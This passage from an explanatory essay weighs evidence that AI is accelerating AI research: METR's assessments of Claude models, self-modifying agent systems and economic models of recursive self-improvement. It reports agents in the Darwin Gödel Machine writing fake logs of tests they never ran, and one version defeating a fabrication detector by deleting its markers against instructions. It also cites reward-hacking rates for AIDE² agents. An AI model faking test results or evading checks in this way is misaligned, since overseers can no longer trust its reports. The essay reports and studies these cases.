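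METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

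METR also tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

This makes METR's result easier to reconcile with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. It also described the model as far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers.

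METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. An index built from benchmarks could rise quickly while agents remained poor at choosing questions or abandoning dead ends. Some news coverage left out this limit. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning the kind of task.

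### Scored and open-ended tests side by side

METR has also tested individual Claude models before their release, sometimes on less well-specified work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Agents in the study by Fei and colleagues also often chose the wrong measures of success to focus on.

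In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The five tasks included a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Including both makes sense because a model could be excellent at shortening a training run and poor at conceptual reasoning. But the ratings provide a standard that a real project would lack, and the agent doesn't have to design or carry out a study. Anthropic said METR's findings were consistent with its own conclusion that AI had not doubled its pace of AI research.

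In assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) added a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) reported that the next version, Mythos 5.2, improved substantially over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

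Models' abilities are becoming hard to measure even on tasks that have scores. METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with the tasks it had, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure. If a model solves nearly every scored task, further testing has to rely more on open-ended tasks, which take longer to set up and judge.

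### Interest and redaction

METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it depends on the companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of the pre-release tests, although METR approved the final text.

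In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Outsiders can check METR's reasoning about the published benchmarks, but they have to trust its judgement on the rest.

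In the public summary of an earlier report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

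The difference mattered because a doubling was relevant to Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can therefore benefit both from reporting fast progress, which impresses customers and investors, and from reporting a figure below a safety threshold, which avoids extra obligations.

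### From delegated tasks to progress

Completed tasks produce progress only if someone can use the results. Suppose a researcher spends six days of a ten-day project running experiments and four choosing and checking them. If agents cut the six days to almost nothing, the researcher finishes in about four days, 2.5 times as fast. If checking the agents' work adds two days, the project takes six, and the speedup falls to about 1.7 times.

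At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and staff working with the models now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude also reviews code automatically. Anthropic ran this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website.

The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed describe something similar. They estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The answers are self-reports, and Google and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI, ran the survey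 with MIT FutureTech. The backlog result is somewhat more credible than the hours saved, because a growing backlog doesn't obviously help sell AI.

OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity rather than research results. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing had also grown. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. That answer shows how much researchers value the agents, but doesn't measure whether they discover more with them.

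OpenAI says much of its research aims to find improvements it can build into its main models. A more direct measure of progress would count the improvements that reach those models and record how much each one helps and whether a person or an agent chose to pursue it.

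## Whether hill-climbing could lead to recursive self-improvement

Counting the improvements that reach a company's main models would show how fast its research is moving now. Forecasting future progress also requires estimating whether these improvements will help produce later ones. That depends on a loop in which better models make research more productive, more productive research finds better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. Task results are evidence about only the first of these steps, and only for the kinds of task that have been measured.

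Forecasters draw three conclusions from these results. Some think that scored work alone can sustain recursive self-improvement. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who were on the core team behind the shadow evaluations, expect agents to speed up narrow kinds of work without causing an intelligence explosion. Others expect agents to gain the judgement they lack and close the gap between scored and open-ended research within a few years.

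### The case that scored work is enough

Developers can already measure much of what makes an AI system better. They can measure efficiency by the computing needed to reach a fixed loss, training recipes by benchmark scores, and agent tools by the share of tasks an agent completes. These improvements don't have to be deep ideas, because small gains multiply. Ten independent improvements of 10% each make a system 2.6 times as efficient.

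A single score can also stay useful for a long time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. People found most of those improvements, and some may have required ideas that small scored changes would never have reached. But any agent that found them could have used the score to confirm that they worked.

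Companies are already investing on this basis. In July, the start-up Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in Amazon's (2026) announcement that the advantage of its autonomous research loops "will compound". Socher has an interest in that prediction, and better evidence comes from research groups that have built small versions of the loop and measured the results.

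### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that tests each change instead. The company built it with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

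1. An archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold.
2. The system picks an agent from the archive, and not always the best one.
3. A fixed procedure reads the agent's code and past results, then writes an instruction about what to improve.
4. The agent edits its own code.
5. The system scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

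The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools, a step for checking their work, and a record of failed attempts. The system did worse when Sakana AI either stopped the agents from improving themselves or removed the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents, so a simple hill-climber would have discarded them.

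The gains carried over to other models when Sakana AI took an agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead.

Some of the system's agents also wrote fake logs of tests they had not run, then read the logs and concluded that their changes had passed. Sakana AI responded by scoring the system on how well it avoided such fabrication. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions forbade this.

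### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because it is tested on programming and also improves itself by programming. This would not work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems doesn't make it better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code, replacing the fixed procedure that wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for self-modification.

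Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. They also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for robots, where the earlier system did poorly without customisation. Their meta agents added a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading Olympiad mathematics. The hyperagents were still good at producing improved agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is some of the best evidence that a system can learn a general skill of improving agents. But people chose the tasks and the scoring, the language model never changed, and in the main experiments a handwritten rule picked which agents to develop further. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

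### Weco's AIDE²

The company Weco applied the idea to an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes Weco's system, AIDE², which has one loop inside another.

1. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of the research agent's code, such as how it searches for solutions or what its prompts contain.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks within a fixed budget.
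3. The system scores the results on data that the research agent never sees.
4. It keeps the rewrite only if the score beats the previous best.

In eight days without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account by a firm that builds agent systems, adds that the outer loop took 100 steps and rejected about 90% of the proposed changes. The two best agents beat a version that Weco's staff had developed over two years, including on tasks the loop had not used. One of them cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their length and used what it saved to search more. Its rate of reward hacking on a separate programming benchmark was 34%, compared with 63% for the starting agent and 42% for the human-built version.

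Comparing eight days with two years overstates the system's achievement, because Weco's staff had already invented the basic method and chosen the tests. The more important result is from a run in which Weco put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop. The agent's results levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the final results were not significantly better. By Schmid's standard, a change is recursive only if it makes the system better at finding further improvements. AIDE² found improvements faster, but there is no clear evidence that it could find better ones. According to Noqta, Weco does not think the system is near an intelligence explosion.

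| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Model, tests, and the procedure that writes instructions | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the agent that rewrites it | Model, tests, and the rule for picking parents | Skill at improving agents carried over to a new subject |
| AIDE² | The research agent's scaffold | Models, tests, budget, and normally the outer agent | Beat a scaffold that people had developed over two years |

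Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort self-improving systems by what they can change: the model's weights, its training data, its objective, its architecture, or the surrounding code. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can change all five, which they considered still theoretical in 2025. The three systems in the table change only the code around a frozen model. Their results show that hill-climbing can improve scaffolds, which is useful but only a small part of building a better model.

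### The ceiling set by a fixed evaluator

All three systems also depend on a test that people wrote. Alex Iacob, who works on self-improving agents at the University of Cambridge, says in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

One reason is that scores get too close to the maximum to show further improvement. If an agent passes 98% of the tasks on a 100-task benchmark, a change that halves its failures will raise the score by one point on average. But the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the loop can no longer distinguish a large improvement from luck. The other reason is that a test can reward only what it measures, as with the single-book groups at Amazon.

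In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) try to raise the ceiling by improving the evaluator along with the agent. They apply this approach in a paper-writing experiment.

1. One AI reviewer marks all the papers for a fixed period, called an epoch. Because the reviewer doesn't change, the marks are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
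3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over if it matches the human decisions better than the current reviewer.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and marks old work again only when it needs to.

The system also limits the effect of luck by ranking candidates on a cautious estimate of their success rate, the fifth percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is the number of successes and F the number of failures. An agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts scores about 0.64, while one with 80 in 100 scores about 0.73. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw success rate because that rate is based on more attempts.

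The method helped even where a reliable test existed. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests produced an agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a fixed-evaluator search of similar cost. No person reviewed the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely, with the strictest accepting 2% of the evolved writer's papers and the most lenient 81%.

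The results for proofs were mixed. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the team's own grader on the panel, the two were level, and the human-designed system produced more proofs that earned full marks.

Iacob and colleagues also found that a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. They corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The final reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But nobody had checked whether the rejected AI papers were bad, so this reward could also teach a reviewer to reject good AI research.

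The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore shifts the limit on self-improvement without removing it. Its evaluators can change, but they still have to match a fixed set of human judgements. This works for marking Olympiad proofs, where experts largely agree. It would be harder for open-ended research, because conference committees often disagree about the same paper and nobody has a large collection of reliable judgements about which questions were worth asking.

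### Faster narrow progress without an explosion

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents will speed up work with clear scores, such as making AI systems more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement, because progress will then depend on whatever agents can't speed up. That could be open-ended research, computing power, data that has to come from physical experiments, or something nobody has noticed yet. For example, few people recognised the importance of energy supplies for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

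The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and agents make a share p of the work s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up if that share is 100 times as fast | Limit |
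|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |

The speed-up can still be large under this law. If the share is 95%, a laboratory would do a year's work in about three weeks. The disagreement is about the size of the share, and when it is close to 100%, small changes in it greatly change the speed-up.

One reply is that the share isn't fixed. In the 80% case, the remaining work would take up 96% of the project's time, which gives the company a strong reason to automate it. If agents could do that work twice as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.8 to 9.3.

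Fast experiments can also replace judgement. Suppose a researcher spends five days choosing the best of 20 ideas and five days testing it. If testing becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes just over five days. But the researcher could instead skip choosing and test all 20 ideas in one day, which would make the project ten times as fast. This works only if the test reliably identifies the best idea and there are enough processors to run it. Agents can write the code for 20 experiments in minutes, but that doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

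A company can also build a proxy, such as a rubric or an evolving reviewer, to score work that would otherwise go unscored. But agents learn to exploit proxies, and if people have to keep repairing the proxies, the repair work becomes the new bottleneck.

Weston and Foerster instead conclude from the same weakness that companies would make faster and safer progress by building AI that works well with researchers than by trying to remove people from the research. They point out that major advances, such as training models to follow instructions, combined new data with new methods and came after many wrong turns. They give no measurements showing that collaboration would be faster, and it might not be for a company whose agents needed little help.

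Kapoor and Narayanan are also less certain than their overall view might suggest. They write that better AI should bring dramatic returns if companies can easily remove the remaining bottlenecks, and they don't know whether recursive self-improvement depends on open-ended research.

### How strong the loop has to be

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, but an explosion requires each round of progress to lead to at least as much progress in the next. Cunningham and eight other economists work out under what conditions this would happen. They call it a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, computing or other outside inputs.

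Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if the second is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

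When algorithms become three times as efficient, models gain 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. For progress to continue at the same pace without more people or processors, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which gives the threshold of about 15% per point.

The researchers roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a year's gain of 7 points would multiply research effort by 1.9 instead of 3.

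A loop of that strength can still speed up progress considerably without causing an explosion. If research effort from other sources rose permanently by 1%, algorithms would eventually become about 2.3% more efficient, compared with 1% without the loop.

The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but also that the effect per point is rising. They take threefold annual progress from a study of pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and they list another estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure, a year's progress would add 15 points and raise research effort 3.7 times, more than the threefold increase required. With tenfold progress but a productivity gain of twofold instead of fourfold, the increase would again be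 only 1.9 times. So the data don't settle which side of the threshold AI companies are on. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The same paper explains how two of the rival views could both be right. It distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could quickly get better at optimising AI while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to check, including the open-ended research in the shadow evaluations.

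A narrow acceleration might also stop by itself. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times as efficient would only about halve the total computing, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have a limit of their own. For example, a program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least in designing new architectures.

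### The case that the gap will close

Agents' poor judgement may improve. The part of research taste that TasteVal measures has improved quickly, although laboratories may not yet be training models for it directly. Jaffe and Sherburn used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, to examine what would happen if this continued.

In that model, the pace of progress after AI automates coding depends heavily on how fast taste improves as models become more capable. One possible outcome is a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index. On TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

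| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's assumptions | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend continues, that taste improves as fast in large AI laboratories as on TasteVal's one-processor tasks, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure improve at the same rate. They took all other settings from Kokotajlo, and under those settings a taste-only singularity was already about as likely as not.

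The assumption about unmeasured taste is the most doubtful. If choosing good problems matters as much as choosing good experiments, but still improves at the rate TasteVal showed before December 2025 (one doubling every 15.7 points), taste as a whole would double about every 7 points, close to the 8 that Kokotajlo originally assumed. The measured trend is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling includes Kokotajlo's figure.

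Jaffe and Sherburn also added their trend to the economists' model, which had left taste out. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental computing about 15% more productive per point. Let E be the share of research spending that goes on experiments, K the share that goes on running AI researchers, and γ the gain in an AI researcher's productivity per point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. The loop then sustains itself if

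0.151E + γK > 0.154.

If a laboratory splits its spending equally between experiments and AI researchers, and γ is 0.25, the left side is 0.20 and the loop sustains itself. The left side falls to 0.13, which is too low, if the laboratory splits its spending equally among human researchers, experiments and AI researchers. A self-sustaining loop therefore depends on AI having already replaced human researchers completely, including in choosing research questions, which agents have so far done badly.

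Forecasters using other methods also disagree. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts in an August 2025 METR survey gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The survey predates the recent acceleration, and Clark's company is trying to build such systems.

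### What would decide between the views

One open question is how much past progress came from work that a score could have guided. Agents can also hill-climb on the choice of data, so the question remains even if most of that progress came from better data, as some people argue.

Evidence on scale weighs more heavily against the view that scored work is enough for recursive self-improvement. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to about 98-fold and 8-fold. An agent that tests ideas on small models because they take less compute could miss much of this progress.

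AI companies could test this using their own records. They could list the improvements in a past model, remove each one to measure its contribution, and check whether a small scored experiment would have revealed it. If such experiments would have found most of the gain, scored work may well be enough for recursive self-improvement. If most of the gain came from new ideas or from results visible only at full scale, Kapoor and Narayanan's view becomes more likely.

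Views also differ on whether models that improve at scored tasks become better judges of open-ended work. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the multiplier on four TasteVal tasks rose about eightfold with the score visible and more than ninefold with it hidden. This suggests that newer models are improving at more than following a score, but the uncertainty intervals are wide, and the versions with hidden scores still gave the models a well-defined problem. The models also invented no new methods on TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite research suggesting that self-sustaining acceleration depends on new ideas.

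The most direct test would be to repeat the shadow evaluations on each new generation of models. Graders shouldn't know which papers are by humans and which are by AI. If acceptance rates rise along with TasteVal scores, the gap is closing. If models become several times as efficient on TasteVal but experts keep rejecting their papers for the same reasons, forecasts shouldn't treat TasteVal's trend as the trend for research taste as a whole.

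The last disagreement is about computing power. If research needs experiments as much as it needs ideas, millions of AI researchers would soon be short of it. Better research taste would help by getting more from each experiment, but it can't replace the computing power needed to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing unless training compute also increases.

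Computing power can also grow, because revenue from better models can buy more processors. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, and it can meet political resistance. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Existing studies of whether AI labour can substitute for experimental computing are inconclusive. A company could test this by randomly giving its teams different amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If extra AI labour helps little without extra processors, the supply of chips and electricity will determine how fast self-improvement proceeds. If teams with plenty of AI labour keep finding improvements on the same processors,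 limited computing is a much weaker reason to expect self-improvement to stall.
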